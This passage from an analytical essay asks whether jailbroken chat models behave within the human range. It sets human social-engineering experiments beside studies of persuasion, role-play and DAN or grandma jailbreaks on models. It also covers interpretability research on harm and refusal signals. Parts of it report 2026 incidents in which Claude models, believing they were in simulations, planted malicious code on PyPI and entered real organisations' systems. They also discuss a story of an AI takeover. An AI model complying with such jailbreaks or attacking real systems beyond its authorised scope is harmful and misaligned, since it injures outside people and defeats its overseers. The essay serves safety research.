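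The nurse studies are also a reason for caution about the claim that almost no human would believe the grandma story. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. In a 2025 study, 414 adults predicted far less obedience than Stanley Milgram had found in his experiments, and even less from themselves than from others. In both cases, the people who made the predictions were not the people who had been tested, so the size of the error is uncertain. The commenter's claim, like Millière's similar intuition, is a prediction about human behaviour that nobody seems to have tested. It is probably right about a grandmother who recites weapon recipes, but it may be wrong about more believable stories.

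Office workers can also be easy targets. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullee, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees with a script for requesting their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% gave up their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned. Half of the visitors also claimed some authority, which made no significant difference.

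Bullée's *Telephone-Based Social Engineering Attacks* describes earlier work in which warning university staff with a leaflet and a subtle reminder significantly reduced the success of an attack. His later summary of his experiments, CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, reports that the attack succeeded with 59% of unwarned staff and that the benefit of the warning disappeared when more time passed before the attack. His research also included a fake telephone call, after which 40% of employees installed software that could have been malicious, according to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

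These experiments show that competent adults often act on a stranger's word. However, a doctor's phone call or a visitor asking for a key is ordinary at work, while the grandma story is bizarre. A con artist who fails with one story also can't easily try another on the same victim, whereas a user can keep starting over with a model that doesn't remember the last attempt.

### Persuasion techniques tried on models

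If models inherit human weaknesses from human writing, techniques that persuade people should also work on models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Call Me A Jerk*, using seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. In 28,000 conversations, it complied 72.0% of the time when the prompt used one of the principles and 33.3% of the time when a similar prompt did not.

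The prompts based on authority come closest to Dr Smith's call. In these, the user claimed that someone had promised the model would help. The model explained the drug synthesis 95.2% of the time when that person was a world-famous AI developer, and 4.7% of the time when he was a man who knew nothing about AI. But most of the other techniques involved little or no deception. One of the most effective was to ask for something harmless first, which raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%.

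Meincke and colleagues point out that these effects are about ten times as large as those typical of experiments on people. The control prompts contained no persuasion, but their wording differed because each had to match a different technique. Across these control prompts, compliance with the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Small talk probably wouldn't change chemists' willingness to help that much, so at least part of the model's sensitivity to wording is unlike ordinary human persuasion.

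The effect has since shrunk but not disappeared. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about making regulated substances, the techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each technique raised compliance in each model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The researchers had chosen substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the averages are weak evidence about requests that models firmly refuse.

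The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. People also become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic.

Some of the newer prompts were short fictions that cast the model as a chemistry student and had another character ask for the synthesis. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the character was an unknown woman and 66% when she was the student's sister. In an example of the authority technique, the character was Marie Curie, who died in 1934, so the model could hardly have believed that she was asking. More likely it responded to the pattern of a student answering a great scientist, which is closer to playing a part than to being fooled.

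The team thinks models respond this way because they have seen many passages in which people defer to experts and treat relatives leniently, and because later training to be polite and cooperative reinforced the pattern. If so, a model can reproduce how people respond to a lie without having anything like a false belief.

But not every human pattern carries over. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a technique in which someone makes a large request, lets the other person refuse it, and then asks for something smaller. Each of the 60 small requests was for an opinion on which institutions in a class deserved some criticism. The large version demanded a ranking of every institution in the class and an insult for anyone who disagreed.

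The table compares some of the models with the people in the original 1975 experiment. The last column shows the odds of compliance after the refusal divided by the odds when the request came first. A figure above 1 means the technique increased compliance.

| Who received the request | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing more | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1975 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 5.0 |
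| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | 0.05 |

The people tested in 1975 were unusually responsive, and a later synthesis of human studies put the odds ratio at only 1.46. Even the models that reacted in the opposite direction may resemble people, because an excessive first request can backfire with people too. Since human responses vary this much, it is difficult to call any particular result inhuman.

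The differences between companies are more informative. All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same, so such large differences probably come from later training. Jordan also found that the technique gave no model a significant gain on requests from public test sets that it had refused. Many of those requests asked for usable instructions or code, as DAN users often do.

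*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Hofling's study. It tested 20 models with unsafe medical orders, such as skipping a patient's follow-up blood tests. In cases built from real hospital discharge notes, the models chose a harmful option 44.4% of the time with no added pressure and 48.6% of the time under the most effective kind of social pressure. A short reminder to check or escalate unsafe orders roughly halved the average rate of harmful choices, from 46.6% to 24.5%.

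This resembles the office keys case, where a warning helped a good deal and a claim of authority changed little. But Omar and colleagues did not test doctors or nurses on the same cases. The high rate without any pressure also suggests that the models would follow many bad orders with or without a convincing reason.

### People and models given the same instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared people and models directly. They asked 390 people to write instructions for another person, or for an AI, to report a series of die rolls for them. Higher reports earned more money, so the writers had a reason to ask for cheating. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to follow them.

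When told to be honest, people and GPT-4 almost always obeyed. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 usually did, but many people reported the true rolls and gave up the money. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. The difference between people and GPT-4 remained when people received instructions written for an AI and GPT-4 received instructions written for people.

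A second experiment used a tax on earnings, with the proceeds going to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

The models were more obedient than people, even though the instructions contained no pretext and nobody tricked them into thinking that a false report was true. This counts against the gullibility argument, because a model may comply with a jailbreak without believing the story. The same obedience could explain some of the response to the persuasion techniques, since a model inclined to obey may need little persuading.

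Cheating on die rolls for a few cents is limited evidence about how models respond to requests for weapon recipes. The companies had trained their models to refuse requests for dangerous instructions, but had probably given little attention to die rolls. When Köbis and colleagues added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message, compliance with requests to cheat fell sharply. The models also dated from 2023 and 2024. And since a substantial minority of people cheated when told to, any single act of cheating by a model was within the range of human behavior, and only the models' rate of cheating was outside it.

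### Why the argument fits the grandma story better than DAN

The grandma prompt has the elements of a con. It contains a claim about the world that someone could believe, however unlikely it is, and believing it would make the request seem kinder and less dangerous.

DAN contains almost no lies, because someone who openly asks for a pretence is not lying about it. A person who went along with DAN would know that the rules of the game were invented and that any recipe they gave was real. Ender, in *Ender's Game*, was in the reverse position because he mistook a real attack for a game.

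The token game in DAN 5.0 comes closest to deception because it threatens the character with extinction, but the user has plainly made up the tokens along with everything else. Even a model that took the threat seriously would have a selfish rather than a moral reason to comply, so it could not be defended as having made a reasonable decision based on false information.

Users can also lie about why they want a piece of fiction, just as someone might get a chemist's help by falsely claiming to be writing a film. Some grandma jailbreaks work this way, including the one that asks for a script in which the grandmother recites malware. The gullibility argument has some force here, but it doesn't explain why the answer needs to be usable. A chemist who believed the claim could describe the scene convincingly without the steps that make the recipe work.

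Even the original grandma prompt combines a false story with an invitation to play a role. A researcher could test these separately by telling a model about the grandmother and asking for the recipe without any role-play, then asking for the role-play while stating that the grandmother never existed. Gullibility would be a good explanation if the model complied only with the first request. If it complied only with the second, it would have used the story as a script without being deceived.

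The commenter who called the assistant a sucker expects the problem to fade, because a superintelligence would presumably see through such silly stories. Persuasion had less effect on newer models, which fits that expectation, though the researchers also changed the requests between the two studies. Jordan's results fit it less well, since susceptibility varied more with the company and model family than with the model's ability. Even a model that couldn't be deceived could still agree to play DAN, because doing so doesn't require it to believe anything false.

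## Which human, and which act, the bound refers to

Whether a person would agree to play DAN depends on which person is meant. Andréoletti compares chat models with people who hold a firm rule against helping with serious harm. On the character view, the models are like authors, and in the gullibility argument they are like a kind employee who can't check a customer's story. One of these people could routinely give a reply that another would never consider, so two critics can agree completely about how a model works and still disagree about whether its behavior is outside the human range.

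### Three reference humans

The writer is anyone who might have written the next lines of the text. A base model is trained directly to imitate this person.

The performer is someone who agrees to play the part that the user describes and knows it is a part. Shanahan and colleagues favour a comparison of this kind in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare the chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre because it has no script to study in advance.

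Shanahan and colleagues also show where the comparison between a chatbot and a human performer breaks down. When a person plays Twenty Questions, the secret object stays the same throughout the game. A chatbot makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, so a user who asks it to redo the final answer may get a different object. They conclude that the chatbot has no true voice behind the roles it plays. A human performer who hears a dangerous request can step out of the role, but on this account a base model has no one behind the role who could do so. They leave open whether the same is true after further training.

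The employee is a person who does the assistant's job, answering strangers' questions on behalf of a company. They can refuse, and may lose the job if something goes wrong.

The table applies these three standards to three kinds of compliance.

| What the model does | The writer | The performer | The employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swears and invents facts as DAN | Inside the range: many people write such lines | Inside: the user asked for an act | Borderline: it breaks most employers' rules but harms almost nobody |
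| Gives real instructions as the grandmother | Inside, but only because a few people would write out the steps | Outside: the scene works without usable steps | Outside, unless the story would fool a careful person |
| Attacks a real system through software tools while in character | Inside as text, though few of the writers would have done it | Outside, once the performer can tell that the target is real | Outside: the job includes checking what one may touch |

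DAN's claim that the Earth looks purple from space is another policy breach that hardly violates a human norm. An employee who invents facts for customers is usually breaking the rules, but a customer who asks for an invented fact knows it is invented.

The grandma prompt separates the three standards more sharply. An improviser could play the grandmother well with made-up ingredients, so a performer who recited the real steps would be disclosing a recipe as well as acting. Only the writer standard clearly permits the real recipe, because someone has written it out.

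When a model has tools, the person who wrote a text is a poor guide to how the model will act. People write threats and plots that they would never carry out, and the text doesn't record their restraint. A film script may call for a character to fire a gun, but it won't usually mention that someone on set checked the gun was empty. A system that learns from scripts therefore learns the performance but very little about the precautions.

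### A true bound or a useful one

Someone who can choose any human as the writer can defend the imitation bound against almost every role-play prompt. If a reply makes sense and draws on things people know, some person might have written it. But the bound then offers little safety, since people have written bomb manuals and calls for genocide, and some have acted on them.

The same problem came up in a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper. A commenter named Geoffrey called their argument naive because some people, including some religious extremists, racists and radical environmentalists, want mass death. A defender of the paper replied that such groups could not afford to train a leading model, and put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million. The defender added that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to cause it.

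The point about cost is not a good answer, because role-play prompts show that training doesn't settle whom a model imitates. The training text already includes extremists' writing, and a user who could never pay for a model can still write a paragraph that makes an extremist the likely author of the next line. The defender's other point is true of people, but it is less reassuring about a model that learns from what people write rather than what they do.

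Even very rare writers matter when a system runs often enough. Suppose one writer in a million would agree to some terrible request, and the system in effect draws a new writer for each conversation. Over 10 million such requests, the chance that it agrees at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Cohen and Hutter's premise that very few humans would accept extinction is therefore not enough to support the argument when it is applied to the writer. The argument then depends mostly on the other premise, that no human has ever controlled humanity.

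Another commenter, Matthew, reached much the same conclusion. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but he thought this was because they won't have godlike powers, not because their motives are human. He would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. The paper's defender thought very few would, but neither of them had any data.

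If the bound refers to the employee, it provides the safety that people hope for. A system that reliably acted as a conscientious person would in the assistant's job would refuse both DAN's crimes and the grandmother's recipe. But training a model to predict internet text does not specifically train it to imitate that person. Conscientious people answering strangers wrote only a small part of the text, and almost none of them had a customer ask them to become someone else. Developers build the assistant mainly through later training, so a chat model that behaves worse than the employee has missed a standard that imitating internet text does not guarantee.

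Performers say awful things in character without hurting the audience because the person playing the part holds back. The text contains little of that person, which is a problem for the otherwise appealing compromise of treating the performer as the human the bound refers to.

### Imitating only careful people

One fix, proposed in *Just Imitate Humans?*, is to imitate only people chosen for their care. In theory this removes the dilemma, because the same people would define both the training target and what counts as safe.

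The obstacle is quantity. If 1,000 careful people each wrote 1,000 words an hour for 1,500 hours a year, they would produce 15 billion words in ten years. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens, and just one trillion tokens is about 750 billion words of English, or about 50 times as much.

Developers would therefore probably train a base model on everyone's writing first, and then train it further on records of the careful people they had chosen. The model would still have learned to write like everyone else, so role-play prompts would test how thoroughly the second stage had replaced that behavior with the chosen group's. If DAN worked, it would show that the model could still imitate people outside the group, but not how people in the group behave.

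If someone managed to train a capable model only on data from the chosen people, the same prompt would directly test imitation. Researchers could send it to those people and compare their answers with the model's. They would need many answers, because a small sample could easily miss rare cases of compliance. If nobody complies in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true compliance rate is roughly 3/n. With fifty trials, that limit is about 6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

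The choice of records would matter as much as the choice of people. Careful people write villains too, so their short stories would bring the original problem back. Records of ordinary office work wouldn't show how they respond to anything like a DAN prompt, so the demonstrators would also have to be recorded dealing with people who were trying to manipulate them. Some of those attempts would succeed, and a model that imitated the demonstrators faithfully would be just as gullible. More than a third of the employees whom Bullee and colleagues had warned still handed over their keys.

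### Stories in which an AI takes over

The verdict also depends on the act. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to human extinction, and one objection they answer resembles a DAN prompt on a much larger scale. It comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, who considers the scenario plausible but not likely. An imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and it predicts how that story continues. In the story the AI takes control and humanity dies out, so the imitator acts as the AI does.

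Cohen and Hutter reply first that this would be a strange thing for an imitator to conclude unprompted, because the true explanation, that its data come from people on Earth, is available to it. They accept that somebody could arrange it on purpose, and mention ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that gave a language model the goal of destroying humanity. Role-play prompts are also written on purpose, so DAN users have shown that the reply gives little protection when a user wants to start the story.

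Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that human authors can't plan a real takeover. They ask the reader to imagine writing a takeover story in an online document while a terminal carries out the character's actions on the internet. The world would be safe because the writer has no working plan to give the character, and an imitator of that writer would be no more dangerous.

On extinction, this answer is convincing for a pure imitator, because connecting an incompetent plan to the internet doesn't make it competent. It is less convincing for today's leading models, because Cohen and colleagues themselves class these as reinforcement learners, and reinforcement learning can give a model skills that the story's writer never had.

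The reply does not extend to smaller acts. Many people know how to empty a bank account or break into a badly protected server, and they have written instructions. A model with tools can write a command that the tool will run, whereas a novelist who writes that the heroine broke into the bank's computers has no effect on any computer. The model may take the character from fiction and the command from engineers and hackers whose commands work. Shanahan and colleagues remark that a user tricked into sending real money would take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

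The thought experiment also leaves out what the author would do after discovering the terminal. Most people would stop typing. Whether a model would stop is a question about conduct, and some accidents in 2026 provided evidence on it.

### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Its longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the testers gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. They told the model it had no internet access, but it did, because they had set up the environment wrongly.

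These incidents matter here because they combined a fictional frame with tools that acted on the real world. They were not jailbreaks, since no user was trying to talk a model out of a refusal. Anthropic had left the usual cybersecurity safeguards off for the tests, hacking was the assigned task, and the models never pursued any other goal.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and waited for its fictional target to install it. It needed an email address to register an account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

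Early on, the model wrote that doing this to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs the original had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly described only 1% that way.

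Anthropic also replayed the episode from just before the model committed to its plan. When the researchers added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When they stated outright that the host was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

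A performer would stop on learning that the gun was loaded, and Mythos 5 also stopped once the evidence was conclusive. But it needed more evidence than a decent performer, who would check the gun on suspecting that it might be loaded. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely went differently. An unreleased research model did test its surroundings and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. That seems to have been partly luck, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the instructions included an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its original target. The test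 had not offered that option, which employees normally have.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue.

All three models fell short of the employee. A professional security tester would be expected to ask when unsure whether a system belonged to the exercise. Parts of the models' behaviour still look human, since people also explain away bad news once they have committed to a plan, and anyone told by the testers that there was no internet might believe it for a while. Nobody has run the same exercise on human testers, so the size of the gap between them and the models is unknown.

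Mythos 5's persistence looks less human. Cohen and Hutter expect an imitator to plan as people do, and they describe human planning as fairly good but "a bit lazy". The model took nearly 1,900 actions trying to capture a practice flag, and was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

Later training is a more likely source of these failures than imitation. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulations. It also rated biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and found that a version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting boundaries averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. In a simulated copy of the PyPI task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

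In a separate test, AISI deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A human author who gave that answer and then kept typing could not claim to be only telling a story.

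None of this contradicts Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction, because the models did nothing close to it and are not pure imitators. It does show that an act in a story is confined to the story only when nobody knows how to carry it out, so their reply is less reassuring than readers might think.

### Refused answers and the ability half

Role-play prompts have almost no bearing on whether imitators will gain superhuman abilities. A successful jailbreak can reveal an ability the model already had but hid by refusing, but it doesn't show that the ability is beyond people. The recipe from the grandmother jailbreak, for example, is decades old. Jailbreaks also tend to make answers worse, so a poor reply from DAN is weak evidence that the model's abilities are limited.

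The choice of reference human also matters for ability. A reply that combines a novelist's villain with a chemist's knowledge might break a bound that refers to one person. If the bound refers to what people can do in groups, a reply would break it only by containing something that no team of specialists could produce.

A system can also outdo people without knowing anything they don't, by working faster, searching more widely, and running as thousands of copies that share what they find. An imitator might stay within the human range in every reply and still, as a whole, do what no human organisation has done. One user's conversation with DAN cannot test for that. The PyPI incident cannot either, because it involved a single copy of the model using a method that human criminals already use.

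## Whether models recognise the harm while they comply

Järviniemi and colleagues tested Mythos 5 by asking it whether an act would harm anyone. This is a crude test, because a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect how it processes a request while complying with it. Researchers have therefore looked at the activity inside models as they read and answer jailbreaks. Their results are relevant to the *Ender's Game* dispute over whether a jailbroken model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one.

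### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for a dangerous recipe but supplies the recipe when asked to play a character. The prompt may have deceived the assistant (the gullibility argument). The model may be voicing a character who would answer (the mixture model). Or the prompt may have suppressed refusal and changed little else.

| Explanation | Signal that the request is harmful | Distance from the default assistant | Signal to refuse |
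|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is deceived | Weakens | Stays small | Weakens |
| The model voices a character | Can stay strong | Grows | Weakens |
| Only refusal is switched off | Stays strong | Stays small | Weakens |

All three explanations predict a weaker refusal signal, so researchers have to measure harm and distance from the assistant to tell them apart.

### How researchers read the signals

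As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The harm signal for a new request is how far the model's activations lie along this direction. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model reads a harmless request. If the model then treats the request as harmful, the direction influences its behaviour and doesn't just correlate with harmful text.

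The subtraction picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful ones are all blunt commands and the harmless ones are chatty questions, the direction will partly measure bluntness. Careful studies reduce this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. It began with plain requests and measured the models' internal activations at the end of each request and just before the reply.

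At the end of the request, the model's internal activations for harmful requests it went on to answer resembled those for harmful requests it refused. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

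The researchers then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the model judges a request as well as whether it declines.

Jailbreak prompts produced a weak refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. A detector built on Qwen2's own harm signal classified 75% of successful persuasion prompts as harmful, even though persuasion seems the kind of jailbreak most likely to involve deception. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, flagged 17.8%. So most of these prompts did not hide the harm from Qwen2, though some of the remaining quarter may have.

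A reader of the forum summary questioned whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline, since in the question test it only produced the word "No". Zhao and colleagues replied that they named the direction for what it does, and that it may simply trigger the wording of refusals. If so, a jailbreak that weakens this direction may be changing how the reply begins, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

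### DAN and other role-play prompts

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the signals for DAN itself. They compared successful DAN prompts with two other kinds of jailbreak: requests reworded by a second language model and requests disguised as programming code. They also took readings from the first 32 tokens of the replies. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
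|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

DAN fits the deception explanation worst, because the harm signal was strong throughout. The reworded requests fit it better at first, since Llama's activity on them was even further from harm than on ordinary harmless prompts. But the harm signal appeared once Llama started to answer, and Llama continued anyway. A deceived person would probably stop if they realised partway through an answer what they were explaining.

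A strong refusal signal did not guarantee refusal. The reworded requests succeeded even though the signal was strong, and on Qwen 2.5 7B, DAN left both signals moderate to strong.

Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from two unrelated collections, so their harm direction may partly track differences in style between the two. They identified the signal that appears during the reply by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may reflect the subject of the text more than any judgement about whether to write it.

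They then trained models to link the two signals, so that activity along the harm direction would also produce a refusal. The success rate of DeepInception, a jailbreak built on fictional scenes, fell from 24.5% to 1.0% on Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% on Qwen. The code disguise's success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%, as we would expect if the model had registered little harm. Ordinary training on the same refusals also cut DeepInception's success rate to 9% on both models, so the link accounts for only part of the improvement.

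Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed matched pairs of requests in four role-play settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and a historical case study. In four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, refusal rates for the harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

These settings resemble professional pretexts more than DAN does, so they should favour deception. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the original difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play:

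share surviving = (d · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the difference in the model's activity without role-play, and d is the difference with it. A value of 1 means the original difference is intact, and 0 means it is gone.

In the later layers of three of the models, when the jailbreak worked, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained just before the reply. When the model still refused, 0.26 to 0.30 remained just before the reply, so most of the difference disappeared even when the jailbreak failed.

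The Llama and Qwen prompts opened with an instruction to be a helpful assistant only when there was no role-play, so the comparison for these models did not isolate the effect of role-play. Gemma had no such instruction in either condition and showed the same pattern.

Restoring the lost difference just before the reply brought refusals back, in some settings every time, but this test used the same requests from which the difference had been calculated. A related edit, tested on other requests, also made models refuse harmless requests more often, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edits therefore show that activity just before the reply controls refusal, but they did not restore the models' ability to refuse only harmful requests.

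### Distance from the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) tested the character explanation on larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's activity as it answered questions in 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and demon. Subtracting the average activity for the roles from the average for the default assistant gave a direction that measures how much the model is behaving as the assistant.

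The team tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the role.

Pushing the models' activity towards the assistant made harmful answers much less common. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when told to play a violent eco-extremist, Llama suggested cyberattacks before the push and boycotts after it. A milder method, which only stopped activity from leaving the assistant's normal range, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four ability tests.

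This is strong evidence that leaving the assistant persona helps cause compliance, as the character explanation predicts. It is not the only cause, because about 40% of the harmful answers remained under the milder method.

The choice of character also matters. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the model complied. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. We would not expect this difference if role-play only switched off refusal.

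The grandma prompt might move a model away from the assistant both by assigning it a role and by presenting the user as grieving. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant when users disclosed emotional distress, even when nobody was trying to jailbreak them.

One of Chowdhury and colleagues' results fits the character explanation less well. They divided their prompts into a persona, a scenario, and instructions about the task and output. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. A scenario can suggest a character without naming one, but much of the effect may have come from the models' training to follow instructions.

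Researchers could also check what sort of character the model is playing. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to individual traits, chiefly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions to the activity made the model show the trait. Stronger activity along the evil direction under a DAN prompt would suggest that the model was voicing a villain, while stronger activity along the sycophancy direction would suggest an assistant too eager to please.

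### Whether all jailbreaks work the same way

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026; first posted in 2024) provides the main evidence on the other side. The paper covers 26 types of jailbreak, including the evil confidant and other personas, on seven open models. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the prompt, as the deception explanation predicts.

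The size of the drop in the harm signal did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. The "evil confidant" prompt succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen 1.5 14B, although it lowered the signal relatively little. The biggest drops came from requests for poems and prompts that hid the harmful request among distractions, but these were not the most successful jailbreaks.

The disagreement with Chowdhury and colleagues may arise partly because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a harmful request has a harm signal of 10 and its harmless partner has a signal of 2. If role-play lowers these to 5 and −1, the harmful request's signal halves, which is the kind of change Ball and colleagues measured. But the gap between the two requests falls only from 8 to 6, so Chowdhury and colleagues' measure would be 0.75. A model could therefore treat everything inside a role-play as less serious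 and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In that case, the role-play would have partly deceived the model, or perhaps the model would be responding reasonably to fiction.

Ball and colleagues also looked for a mechanism common to different jailbreaks. For each type, they calculated how it changed the model's activity, then reversed that change while the model read other types. This stopped most of the other jailbreaks, far more than a random change of the same size did. The correction usually worked less well when they left the harm direction out of it. In Vicuna 13B, for instance, the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded rose from about 2% to 48%. They concluded that a weaker harm signal is a central part of how jailbreaks work, but not the only part.

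Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less in common between jailbreak methods. They collected 10,800 attempts using 35 methods on five open models, and trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activity whether an attempt would succeed. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on methods they were trained on, and over 80% for three of the models. On a method left out of training, they usually averaged below 70% and often did worse than guessing.

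Both findings could be true, since many jailbreaks may push a model in a similar direction while the details that separate a successful attempt from a failed one differ between methods. Kirch and colleagues also accept that their classifiers might have missed a common feature. Either way, we can't assume that a result for reworded requests or code also holds for DAN.

### What a harm signal can mean

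The evidence on DAN counts against simple deception, in which the model mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one. It also supports one of Andréoletti's premises, that models can tell such requests are bad. They may have learned this partly from human writing. The exploratory report *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that harm directions taken from late in a model's original training could already influence the finished chat model, though directions taken after further training influenced it much more.

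A model could still be deceived, in a subtler way, even when its harm signal is strong. Someone who believes the story about the heart attack and explains how to start the car knows that thieves could use the method, but thinks this case is an exception. None of the harm directions measures whether a model treats the request as justified.

The signal is also consistent with either acting or knowing wrongdoing. An actor who reads out a poisoner's confession understands that poisoning is harmful, and so does a person who knowingly helps a poisoner. They differ in whether they think anyone will really be hurt. Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to this question by looking in Llama for activity that separates carrying out a scenario from analysing it. They found activity that affected compliance, but its effects also changed with the wording of the instructions, so they could not identify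 a stable distinction.

A better test would use many prompts that describe the same danger, some as real and some as fictional, and look for a direction that separates the two. If DAN's replies fell on the fictional side, the model would resemble an actor who had not noticed that the recipe worked outside the play, and if they fell on the real side, it would resemble someone who knew and helped anyway. Humans do that too, so even the second result would break only a version of the bound that refers to a performer or a conscientious employee.

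A single test should measure harm, refusal and distance from the assistant. So far researchers have mostly measured them separately, on different models and prompts. Most of the models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and all were open, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

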